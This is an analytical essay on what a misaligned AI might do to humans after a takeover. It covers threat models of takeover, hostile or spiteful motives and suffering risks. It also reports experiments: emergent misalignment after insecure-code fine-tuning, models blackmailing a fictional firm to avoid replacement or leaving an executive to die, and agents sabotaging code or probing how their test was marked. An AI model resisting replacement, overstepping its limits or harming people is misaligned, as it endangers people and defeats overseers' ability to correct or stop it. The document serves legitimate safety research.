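Christiano thinks an AI would probably care about people at least slightly. His evidence is humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know. People spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, including creatures that can do nothing for them in return. A mind whose desires come from many sources has many chances to end up giving at least a trillionth of its concern to others. Training puts little pressure on an AI to lose such a small motive, because it barely affects performance. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being considerate, which could make them care somewhat about others, as evolution did with people.

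Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of care would be enough to spare people, but thinks creating that much is no easier than creating complete care. In the *Transcript* of a Q&A with the podcast Bankless, he compares it to a computer that nearly always runs a simple old operating system and only occasionally runs Windows 11, because somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. Soares likewise thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

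The comparison would hold if an AI had to understand and want everything that makes a human life go well, but leaving people alone might require much less. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture could come to respect the boundaries of other beings in general. It would avoid violating people's boundaries because they already existed, even if it had no wish to create people and no special liking for them, and it would treat intelligent octopuses the same way.

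Yudkowsky has also argued that human kindness is the result of many accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, couldn't calculate precisely who would repay them, usually lived among allies, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. A different history might have produced no kindness. Christiano draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten unrelated features of human history each encouraged kindness, it probably arises easily, and other minds will have had their own features that encourage it. He concedes that most human evolution happened before people were clever, whereas developers continue to train AI systems as they become more capable. Long training on tasks where kindness was a handicap could eventually remove it.

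A reader of Greenblatt's notes raises a better objection. If training had made an AI really care about people, it probably wouldn't have seized power, so that part of the training probably failed in any AI that does take over. The reader puts the chance that care from training would save people at about 1 per cent, and the chance that an AI would care even slightly, for any reason, at no more than 10 or 15 per cent. Greenblatt puts the chance of a slight motive to spare people at about 85 per cent.

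The reader is right that a takeover would be evidence of failed training. But an AI could care far too little about people to give up a takeover and still care enough to accept a month's delay. If it valued people's survival at a millionth of everything it could achieve, that would hardly affect its decision to seize power, but would be about 66,000 times the value needed to justify the delay. The objection is therefore a strong argument that the AI wouldn't care substantially about people, but a weaker one that it wouldn't care even slightly. The percentages on both sides are still intuitions, because no experiment can yet detect a motive that small.

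### How much slight care must achieve

The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for every person it kills, gains 1,000 points for every star it can use as it likes, and gains only 10 for every star it gives to people. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, far more than it could gain from the Sun, so it seems the AI would spare everyone but give them nothing more than they needed.

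With these numbers, however, it would probably kill them. If there are 10<sup>20</sup> stars within reach, they are worth 10<sup>23</sup> points. Eight billion points are less than a tenth of a trillionth of that total, and a month's delay would lose almost 200 times as many points. So an AI that gives some fixed value to each human life might still kill people if that value is too small compared with everything else it could do, over distances and times that people rarely consider. An AI that gained little from extra stars once it had plenty, as many people do with money, would spare people even if it valued each life much less.

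Even an AI that cared enough might use the resources for something else it liked better. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could use the same $5 to help them develop into creatures with richer lives. Similarly, an AI that liked human-like minds might prefer to build new ones. A slight preference for people does not guarantee them a slight share of the resources, because an AI can give everything to the option it likes best instead of dividing resources in proportion to its preferences.

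Christiano replies that ordinary kindness is directed at creatures that exist. Someone who wanted to help a weaker species and could talk to it would ask what it wanted, and would change the plan if it objected to being killed and replaced. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that a very powerful mind would still be kind in this way after long reflection. He says that after thinking it through, he might see no reason to favour beings who are alive now over others who could exist. Greenblatt finds it implausible that most people would reach this conclusion and let humanity die out.

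Which of them is right about AI matters a great deal in practice, because care for particular living people can't be satisfied with substitutes, while care for human-like minds in general easily can. Christiano's argument from human behaviour supports the first kind, since people do grow attached to individuals, but it is weak evidence about an AI whose wishes formed in a different way. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people and change them to suit itself. He wasn't sure whether his confidence in his own position was above 90 per cent.

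### Buyers in space and in other branches of history

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else would pay it to. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens who wanted humanity to exist. It could scan everyone's brain, store the scans and sell them to the aliens later, which would probably use a trillionth of its resources or less. Soares considers this plausible. But everyone on Earth would already have died, perhaps a billion years before the sale. He can imagine humanity being left with something small after a takeover, such as an alien zoo, an asteroid turned into a computer or, with luck, a star.

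The reader who doubted Greenblatt thinks aliens are the most likely reason for an AI to spare people, but gives this only a 5 to 10 per cent chance. The aliens would have to want humans in particular to survive, because aliens who were merely kind could use the same resources to support a trillion happy creatures of some other sort. Greenblatt replies that sparing people would take so few resources that a tiny fraction of aliens could provide them, even if most were uninterested.

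A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that reputation could protect people even if they gave the AI nothing in return. An AI that destroyed its makers might look like a dangerous partner to any other AI it later met, while sparing them would take few resources and show that it could be trusted. Another commenter replies that other AIs might think people no more capable of making a bargain than rocks, and so learn nothing about the AI's reliability from how it treated them. Superintelligent AIs would also presumably have better ways to check each other's reliability.

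Another proposal relies on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and people may keep control of AI in some of them. Those people could use a small part of their universe to pursue the goals of an AI that took over in another branch, provided that it spared the people there. If each side could predict that the other would keep this bargain, both would get more of what they wanted than they would without it.

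Soares has argued that such reasoning doesn't make AI systems friendly, because a clever AI cooperates only when it expects to get more of what it wants. If people release it without being able to tell whether it will honour a deal, it can break the deal and keep everything. If they understood its mind well enough to tell, they could probably have built a trustworthy AI instead. This is a good objection to bargaining with an AI today, but the proposal about branches relies on people who already have superintelligent help to do the predicting.

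He has other objections to that version. The survivors wouldn't know whether the AI in another branch wanted, say, paperclips or golden obelisks. They might also prefer to spend the resources on good lives in their own universe. And there may be too few survivors to offer enough in trade. A 20 per cent chance of success doesn't necessarily mean that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, because past events may already have settled the outcome without our knowing it. If success would now require 75 lucky quantum events in a row, each with a 50 per cent chance, the successful branches would be so rare that all their resources could hardly obtain one star for the others. One reply is to count from an earlier point, such as 200 years ago, when more futures were still open.

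### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

Early versions of the simulation argument were meant to convince an AI that people today were simulating it and would reward or punish it for how it treated them. Soares thinks the AI would easily find out the truth, because the real world contains far more computing power than people can put into a simulation, and because it would be hard to fake something like a stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades.

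A more careful version supposes that people keep control of AI and eventually settle a large part of the universe. They could then simulate many worlds on the verge of building powerful AI, in enough detail to fool a system that had only just taken over. They would give resources in the real universe to any simulated AI that spared the people in its world. An AI that had just taken over our own world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare people in case it was. To earn the reward, it would have to commit to sparing them before it became intelligent enough to find out whether its world was simulated.

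We can work out when such an offer would be attractive. Let q be the chance that a civilisation like ours keeps control, s the share of its resources that it spends on the rewards, and C the share that a real AI loses by sparing people. Assume that the AI values resources equally wherever they are, and that both sides would control equally large regions. Sparing people is then the better choice if:

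q × s > (1 − q) × C

The number of simulations does not affect the result, because running more of them makes an AI more confident that it is in one but also divides the reward among more copies. If C is the loss from a month's delay and q is 10 per cent, the successful civilisation would have to give up only about one part in 7 billion of its resources. That is still much more than the ten planets per AI that a version of this proposal suggests. Ten planets would be generous compensation for giving up one planet, but a month's delay would lose the AI more than a billion stars.

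Under the formula, if q is as small as Soares's remark about 75 coin tosses implies, the successful civilisation would have to give up hundreds of billions of times everything it had. So the bargain can only work if civilisations like ours keep control reasonably often, and the better their chances are, the less the successful ones have to give up.

Soares sees no particular reason to think that simulators would reward kindness. He says they might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for something arbitrary, such as making molecular corkscrews. Supporters reply that the descendants of people who built AI would be especially interested in simulating this moment, and that some people already say they would pay for such simulations. They argue that a minority of descendants would be enough if they could afford the simulations, even if most thought them a waste of money.

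This reply makes the bargain possible, but the AI would still have to take it seriously. It might care only about the universe it can see, or reject this way of reasoning about where it is. It might also think other simulators are equally likely to reward the opposite behaviour. Greenblatt acknowledges that an AI might not care about such trades at all. The AI might also work out these arguments only after its factories had killed everyone.

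### When slight care fails

Greenblatt thinks that even if an AI had a slight motive to spare people, there is about a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't be enough. Impatience is one reason. The loss from a month's delay is tiny only for an AI that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. An AI that valued results 1 per cent less for every year it had to wait, which would be a modest rate for a human investor, would lose about 0.08 per cent of the value of its plans in a month. That is more than 50 million times the loss calculated above, and over 800 times what an AI would give up to spare people if it valued their survival at a millionth of everything else.

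However, impatient AI systems are less likely to take over. Much of what they wanted might have lost its value to them by the time they won, and they would be more inclined to accept a deal from people if it benefited them sooner.

Even patient AI systems could have to give up a lot to spare people if they were competing with each other. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two equal AI systems have industries that double every month, and each system's final share of the universe depends on its size when they stop competing. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third. Even a two-day pause would reduce its share by more than one percentage point. If both paused for the month, they would together lose only 15 trillionths of the universe, but neither can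 safely pause alone.

An agreement between competing AI systems would solve this problem, and they might be better at reaching one than people are. But it wouldn't necessarily help people, since the AI systems could divide the universe peacefully and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Soares expects little prolonged fighting over resources because he thinks a single AI is likely to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, competition is a smaller danger and an indifferent AI is a relatively larger one.

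Some people also expect competition between AI systems to eliminate any slight care for people over time, but that care might survive. They think AI systems would design their successors and the most aggressive would spread fastest, until none cared about people. However, a patient AI that cared slightly about people could be just as aggressive as its rivals during the competition and act on its care once it was secure, although people might not survive that long.

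Finally, an AI might care about people but never get around to saving them. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work. A company whose directors would all pay a few pounds to save a rare beetle on a building site may still destroy it, because checking for beetles is nobody's job. AI systems planning a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, since they could give the task to a copy of themselves with very little effort. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely. The AI systems would have to act early, however. If the factories doubled their energy use every two months, they might have only a year or two to decide to spare people.

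## Indifferent, hostile and distorted motives

An AI system that cared slightly about people might let them live after a takeover, and one that didn't care at all might kill them while building factories. But an AI could also want something from people, or want something to happen to them. Once it has secured power, its attitude to people largely determines whether the harm is limited to their deaths or becomes something worse.

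### Four kinds of motive

Imagine an AI system that runs a region's water supply and that nobody can switch off. It could harm the people who live there for four different reasons:

- Indifference: the AI diverts the river to cool its data centres, and the towns downstream run dry.
- Harm as a means: the AI cuts off a town's water until officials drop a plan to replace it with another system.
- Hostility: the AI poisons the water because it wants people to suffer, and gains nothing else by it.
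- Distorted care: the AI learned in training to value satisfied customers, so it adds a drug that makes people report satisfaction however ill they are. It values something that resembles people who are well, but not their welfare.

Officials could end the blackmail by giving in, and they might end the drought by finding the AI another way to cool its data centres. Neither approach would help against hostility or distorted care, because the AI's aim would concern the people themselves. All four motives could lead to what Gruetzemacher calls adversarial loss of control, which covers any AI system that deliberately undermines human control, whatever its motive.

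The motive also affects how the harm grows with the AI's power. If an indifferent AI kills everyone, nobody is left for it to hurt. A hostile AI has a reason to keep its victims alive and to create more of them. So does an AI with distorted care if it wants as many of its imitation people as possible. In both cases, the harm can keep growing for as long as the AI keeps gaining resources.

### Disaster without hatred

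An AI could kill people out of indifference, without the resentment that often drives AI systems in fiction. The standard version of this argument goes back to Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He was discussing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange the whole solar system to suit its goal. People would die unless the AI took their survival into account when choosing the new arrangement.

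Yudkowsky later made the same point to the economist Bryan Caplan, arguing that an AI that wants paperclips ends up with fewer of them if it leaves you alive. Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice, but found some of Yudkowsky's other claims too full of jargon to judge.

Like Soares's later argument, this one shows only what an indifferent AI might do, not that AI systems will be indifferent. It also doesn't depend on nanotechnology, since heat from ordinary factories could kill people too.

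### Suffering on a larger scale than extinction

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that suffering risks, in which suffering reaches an astronomical scale, are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) says that people who care most about preventing suffering have a bigger reason to worry about AI than extinction. It adds that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes is easier than achieving one very good one, which is the rationale for design measures against the worst outcomes.

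The claim about severity is easier to support than the claim about probability. An AI that spent a billionth of Bostrom's 10<sup>54</sup> possible years of experience on minds in pain would create 10<sup>45</sup> years of suffering. Everyone who has ever lived has had only a few trillion years of life in total. So a very small hostile motive could cause far more suffering than all of human history has contained, just as slight care could save everyone alive. This assumes that minds on computers can suffer, which nobody knows, and that suffering can be added up across minds.

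An indifferent AI could also create suffering on this scale, though a hostile one is more likely to. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, points out that an AI interested only in paperclips would have no inhibition against simulating people or animals in unbearable pain if the simulations helped it with some task.

### Threats against people

Threatening to hurt people works only on someone who cares about them. Suppose two AI systems are dividing up space and one of them wants people to do well. The other might threaten to torture people unless it gets a larger share. Nobody gets hurt if its rival gives in. If the rival refuses, the threatening AI gains nothing from the torture itself, but it may go ahead so that others will believe its next threat.

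In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions threats as a way people could end up worse than dead. The AI that controls them might issue the threat itself, or another system might pay it to carry one out. But he finds it unclear why anyone would take such an interest in a small, powerless group.

An AI could harm people to put pressure on a rival AI that cares about them. It wouldn't need to hate them, yet the harm could be much worse than what most indifferent AI systems would do. This makes it less reassuring if an AI cares slightly about people. It may keep its factories from killing them, but its care gives every rival a reason to take them hostage. The AI could try to protect them by committing never to give in to threats, which works if its rivals learn of the commitment in time. But if a rival has already committed to punishing any refusal, the people suffer anyway.

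### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. All three authors work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies suffering risks. Their definition covers wanting to harm others in general, to take revenge or to harm a particular group. An AI that punished cheats only to deter them wouldn't be spiteful, because it would stop if the punishment had no effect.

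A spiteful AI might create suffering because it values suffering. Spite also makes destructive conflict between AI systems more likely, because an agent that is glad to see its opponent lose resources is less bothered by losing its own.

Two AI systems want the same resources, worth 100. A war would destroy 40 and leave 60 to the winner, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 30 from a war, so each should accept any settlement that gives it at least 30. They can agree on any split from 30–70 to 70–30.

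Now suppose each also counts every unit its rival gets as half a unit lost. By the same reasoning, each now needs at least 43, and the range of possible agreements shrinks to between 43–57 and 57–43. If each dislikes its rival's gains as much as it likes its own, both will accept only an equal split. Even a slight disagreement about who would win could then start a war.

Macé and colleagues think AI conflicts matter most for the value of the future when at least one side shares human aims fairly closely, since AI systems that ignore what people want would waste most of the future anyway. People alive at the time would have a more immediate reason to fear a war, because it might kill them.

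Spite could arise during training in several ways. If developers train AI systems against each other and keep whichever scores highest, an agent can win by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own, so the training may reward a desire to harm others. Spite can also be useful because opponents give in more readily to an agent that they expect to fight even when fighting harms it too. AI systems might copy spite from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing, or might develop it by generalising badly from training. For example, agents may learn to threaten a punishment so drastic that nobody ever provokes it. Training then never corrects the punishment for being excessive, because it is never carried out.

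### When a nearly right goal is worse than a wrong one

Tomasik argues that an AI with a slightly wrong goal may cause more suffering than one whose goal has nothing to do with people. If an AI's goal is to create happy minds, it will make enormous numbers of minds, so a mistake in its definition of happiness could be disastrous. An AI built to make paperclips has no particular reason to make anything that can feel.

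Tomasik gives two examples and warns that both are too simple. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of what people value, but an error turns a plus into a minus, and the AI works to produce the opposite. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it misunderstands slightly and builds brains that suffer from severe mental illness. He expects far less intense suffering in this second case because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

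People sometimes make errors of this kind. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. Charles Delavan replied that it was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. An error closer to SignFlip happened at OpenAI, where researchers reported in 2019 that a bug had reversed the reward while a language model was training overnight. The model learned to write the sexually explicit text that its human raters had marked down most heavily.

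Tomasik also does a rough calculation, which assumes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while a reversed goal would add nearly all the rest. On these numbers, adding the goal does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million. By the same logic, the risk of a near miss is lowest if nobody tries to align AI or if everybody succeeds, and highest somewhere in between.

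The calculation depends entirely on SignFlip, which requires an AI that holds a complete account of human values in a form that one error can reverse. Developers don't build today's models that way, and OpenAI's researchers noticed their mistake once they saw the results. The milder example is more plausible, but Tomasik doubts his own conclusion about it. An AI that was nearly right about happiness would probably avoid torture, whereas an AI with the goal of making paperclips might allow it. An AI that was wrong about what minds need in order to feel anything might also create fewer minds that can suffer. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses cause more suffering overall.

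### Reasons to think such motives rare

Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for how they treat people. This makes goals about people, whether kind, hostile or distorted, much more likely than if goals were chosen at random. An AI with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be indifferent to people, because most conceivable goals have nothing to do with them.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI could pick up such a goal from training in which people feature heavily. He still gives only an 8 per cent chance that an active wish to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, would cause many deaths after a takeover, and a 4 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. He argues that an AI that thought about its aims would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about the people who happen to be alive. An AI that liked approval, for instance,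 might decide that the approval didn't have to come from humans.

These figures don't separate hostility from distorted care. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains without consent so that they approve of it. His argument is also more about people now alive than about the long-run future. An AI that lost interest in real people could still fill space with imitations. The reader of his notes who doubted that training would make an AI care writes that if any goal about people did survive in an AI that took over, crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock would nearly always satisfy it. Simulations that crude might feel nothing, so the future might be wasted but not full of pain.

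Anyone who dismisses hostility because AI systems will reflect on their aims should also be less confident that these systems will continue to care slightly about us. If reflection tends to make them drop specific aims about the people now alive, it may also make them drop a wish to protect those people. Greenblatt can reply that training in considerate behaviour and payments from outsiders would still make care more common than hostility.

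Macé and colleagues point out that agents generally try to preserve their preferences, which is a reason to expect less change. An AI that valued revenge might see no reason to stop valuing it. They note that few people want to do great harm to everyone, but a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere, and people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Hatred of other groups has contributed to genocides, and some religions condemn sinners to eternal torment. If AI systems resemble people in this respect, the main danger is hostility towards particular people, such as those who tried to shut them down.

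### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

The best-known evidence of hostile language in AI models comes from a programming experiment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first released the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, giving it additional training on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

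The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband could hire a hitman. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues measured this by having another AI model score each answer for harm and discard incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50 per cent. But some of the questions practically invited misaligned answers. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was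 only 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't change in the same way either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. They found a similar effect after training GPT-4o on lists of numbers with negative associations, such as 666, especially when the test questions imitated the format of the training data.

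Hostile text is weak evidence of a stable hostile aim. An AI with such an aim would pursue it across many situations and hide it when revealing it would be risky. GPT-4o gave harmless answers to most of the questions, and Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. They also acknowledge that their tests may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice.

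### Where the hostility comes from

One explanation is that the model already contains a hostile character. Betley and colleagues cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside a model. In that research, training on insecure code strengthened the pattern, which then appeared when the model answered unrelated questions. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), such features both predict and control the misalignment.

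*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two ways this could happen. The model might treat bad code as evidence about who wrote it, and then answer everything as that kind of author would. Or the broad change could be a side effect, because the internal adjustments that help the model write insecure code also affect its other behaviour. The paper finds that, in one openly available model, broad misalignment works through a set of persona features that existed before the fine-tuning. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises other research, which found that it is easier for a model to become a worse character altogether than to learn one bad habit.

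If this is right, an AI doesn't have to acquire hostility from scratch, because human writing contains plenty of villains and training may simply make one of them more prominent. That is a good reason not to dismiss hostile AI as absurdly unlikely. It also limits Greenblatt's argument, which concerns AI systems that think carefully about what they want. An AI that adopted a villain's role while it controlled something dangerous could do great harm before it reflected on what it wanted. However, an AI that adopted the role in only some of its answers would be poorly suited to a long, patient takeover.

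### Follow-ups on newer models

Ordinary developers rarely train a model only on bad examples. Betley and colleagues report that when other researchers mixed harmful and benign data, insecure code had to make up at least 75 per cent of the examples to cause the effect. Training on good examples afterwards also reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when the researchers added instructions that made the conversation look like a coding task, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

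A broader test shows large differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including anti-human sentiment. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

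If a model's rate rises from 10 to 55 per cent, for instance, the change is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. A change of 0 means the training made no difference, and 1 is the worst possible result. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Anti-human sentiment | Deception | All eight behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.462 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.354 | 0.446 | 0.306 |
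| Gemma-3-4B | 0.254 | 0.583 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.244 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.241 | 0.587 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.408 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.066 | 0.425 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The two most recent models, at the bottom of the table, changed least. This might mean that newer models resist the effect, but the evidence is weak. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched. Gemma-4-31B became noticeably more deceptive but only slightly more hostile to people, which suggests that deception and hostility don't always go together. Ministral-3-14B, at the top, also lost some of its general ability, so part of its high score may reflect poorer answers rather than worse motives.

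Training on insecure code, the original dataset, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across these models on Betley's eight questions. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset and used AI judges, so other training settings might give different results.

### Blackmail and death in simulations

In its agentic misalignment experiments, published in June 2025, Anthropic let models from several companies read a fictional firm's emails and take actions. The emails could reveal that the firm planned to replace the model, or that the firm's plans now conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Some models responded with blackmail. In one version, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, did so in 96 per cent of runs.

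In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and models often left him to die by not reporting the emergency. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers called this scenario "egregious" and "highly improbable".

In these examples, the model harmed its victims because they stood in the way of its goal or survival. A hostile model would also hurt people who posed no threat and whose suffering gained it nothing, and the experiments show no sign of that. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were mainly trying to find out how their test was marked, which doesn't suggest hostility either.

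The results bear most on how severe the harm would be while people can still stop an AI, because that is when hurting them helps it. They also suggest that a model's training to avoid harm can give way when harm is useful, which is a reason to doubt that an AI's slight care for people would protect them during a takeover. But the scenarios were fictional, and the models may have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on misalignment reads too much into model behaviour because its concepts are vague and its experiments don't establish causes. Their criticism applies to anyone who concludes from these tests that models fear death or wish people ill.

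Anthropic has since blamed the behaviour on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. This resembles the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, since in both cases the model behaves like a character it has read about. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) adds that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training, and that the behaviour was one of several problems the assessment found.

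Retraining seems to have stopped the behaviour in the original tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in those tests, and that teaching principles together with examples worked better than examples alone. Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario and also got mostly refusals from several companies' models, but it warns that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. A model may have learned to recognise a famous test without becoming safer elsewhere.

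*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent failures of a different kind, in which frontier models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. None of these is an obvious case of wanting to hurt people, and a model that coaches a whistleblower may even be trying to protect them.

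## If people survive without power

An AI system that took over without wanting anyone hurt, and that cared enough about people to leave them space and resources, might leave all eight billion of them alive. The harm to them would depend on how they lived and on whether it is wrong to rule people well without their consent. What the AI system did with the rest of the resources would determine how bad the takeover was for the long-run future.

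### How the survivors might live

Daily life might go on much as before. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the AI researcher doubts that any single AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their work for property, which might well leave people better off. If the AI systems kept their bargains, this wouldn't be a takeover as defined here, but life after a real takeover could look similar. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that AI systems that wanted human labour could get rich and hire people. To stop people from threatening them, the systems might only have to restrict access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. People would still have jobs and friends, and might even have elections, provided the results decided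 nothing important.

In another version, people keep Earth and the AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Bales suggests that AI systems might settle for this because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that taking Earth isn't worth the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith questions whether people could go on sharing power with misaligned AI systems for long, because systems with long-term goals that had already seized power, and that nobody could correct, would have reasons to seize more.

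Living in a shelter is a poorer version of the same arrangement. If industry has ruined the surface, the people inside depend on the AI systems for air, water and food, so those systems can demand almost anything from them.

People who lived on as uploads would be even more dependent, because whoever owns the computer can pause, copy or edit them. Greenblatt counts unwanted uploads as deaths, and in his notes for Redwood Research he also doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. Consent is a reasonable test in normal times, but it would be hard to apply after a takeover because people would have little freedom to refuse. For example, someone might agree to a brain scan only because the oceans are about to boil.

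AI systems could also change what people want, either by rewiring their brains or, more mildly, by persuading them over many years. Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping people's beliefs and preferences, so that people freely choose whatever suits the AI systems. A reader in an online discussion thought the most efficient way for an AI to preserve the human species would be to keep people unconscious in self-sustaining containers, an outcome that would look like a complete success if we judged it only by the number of survivors.

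### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. You have power over someone if you can get them to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't. Money, machines and knowledge give you the power to do things.

The usual argument for expecting a takeover is that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Bales points out that this is an argument about the power to do things, which one side can gain without the other losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain too. So anyone who thinks that powerful AI systems will leave people powerless still has to explain how. He describes three forms this could take:

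- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but this isn't domination if the players agree to it and the coach acts for their benefit.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

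Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement can each occur without the others. An AI system that pays its human workers well, but would force them to work if they refused, dominates them without incapacitating them. One that uses up the world's farmland but never gives anyone an order incapacitates people without directing them. People who run Earth well while AI systems settle the galaxy are mainly disenfranchised.

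Bales thinks the argument for domination works best for AI systems of middling strength. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one wouldn't need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure that it exists. If it does, a system might dominate people while in that range and then leave them alone once it became stronger. But a very strong system might still incapacitate people by taking the resources they need.

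The outcome also depends heavily on how ambitious the AI systems are. A system whose goal is to judge one share purchase within the next minute has little reason to take over the whole of civilisation, but a system whose goal is to keep making more money might have one. Bales concludes that people would probably lose power if AI systems became vastly more capable than people and pursued unlimited goals, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

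### What is still wrong if everyone is well

If AI systems ran the world so well that nobody was poor, ill or afraid, incapacitation would mostly disappear. How completely it would disappear depends on what makes a life good. If a good life consists of feeling good or getting what you want, people who have good lives can't have lost much. If it also includes achieving things through your own efforts, people who have machines to meet their every need may live pleasantly but no longer be able to build a good life for themselves.

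Domination is harder to get rid of. Bales discusses a tradition, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which one person dominates another by being able to interfere at will, even if they never do. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still dominated. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to AI and concludes that even friendly AI would be our master.

Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems actually use their power. He thinks that using it for their own purposes is domination even if people happen to benefit, though the benefits may outweigh the harm of being dominated. AI systems that respected people might also set up institutions to restrain other AI systems, much as a constitution restrains a government. This could reduce domination without returning any power to people.

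Disenfranchisement concerns who shapes civilisation, so high welfare does nothing to reduce it. It is less clear how much any one person would lose, because almost nobody today has a noticeable effect on the course of history, and most people's influence would hardly change. But they would lose their membership of a species that decides its own future, which some people value greatly and others rarely think about.

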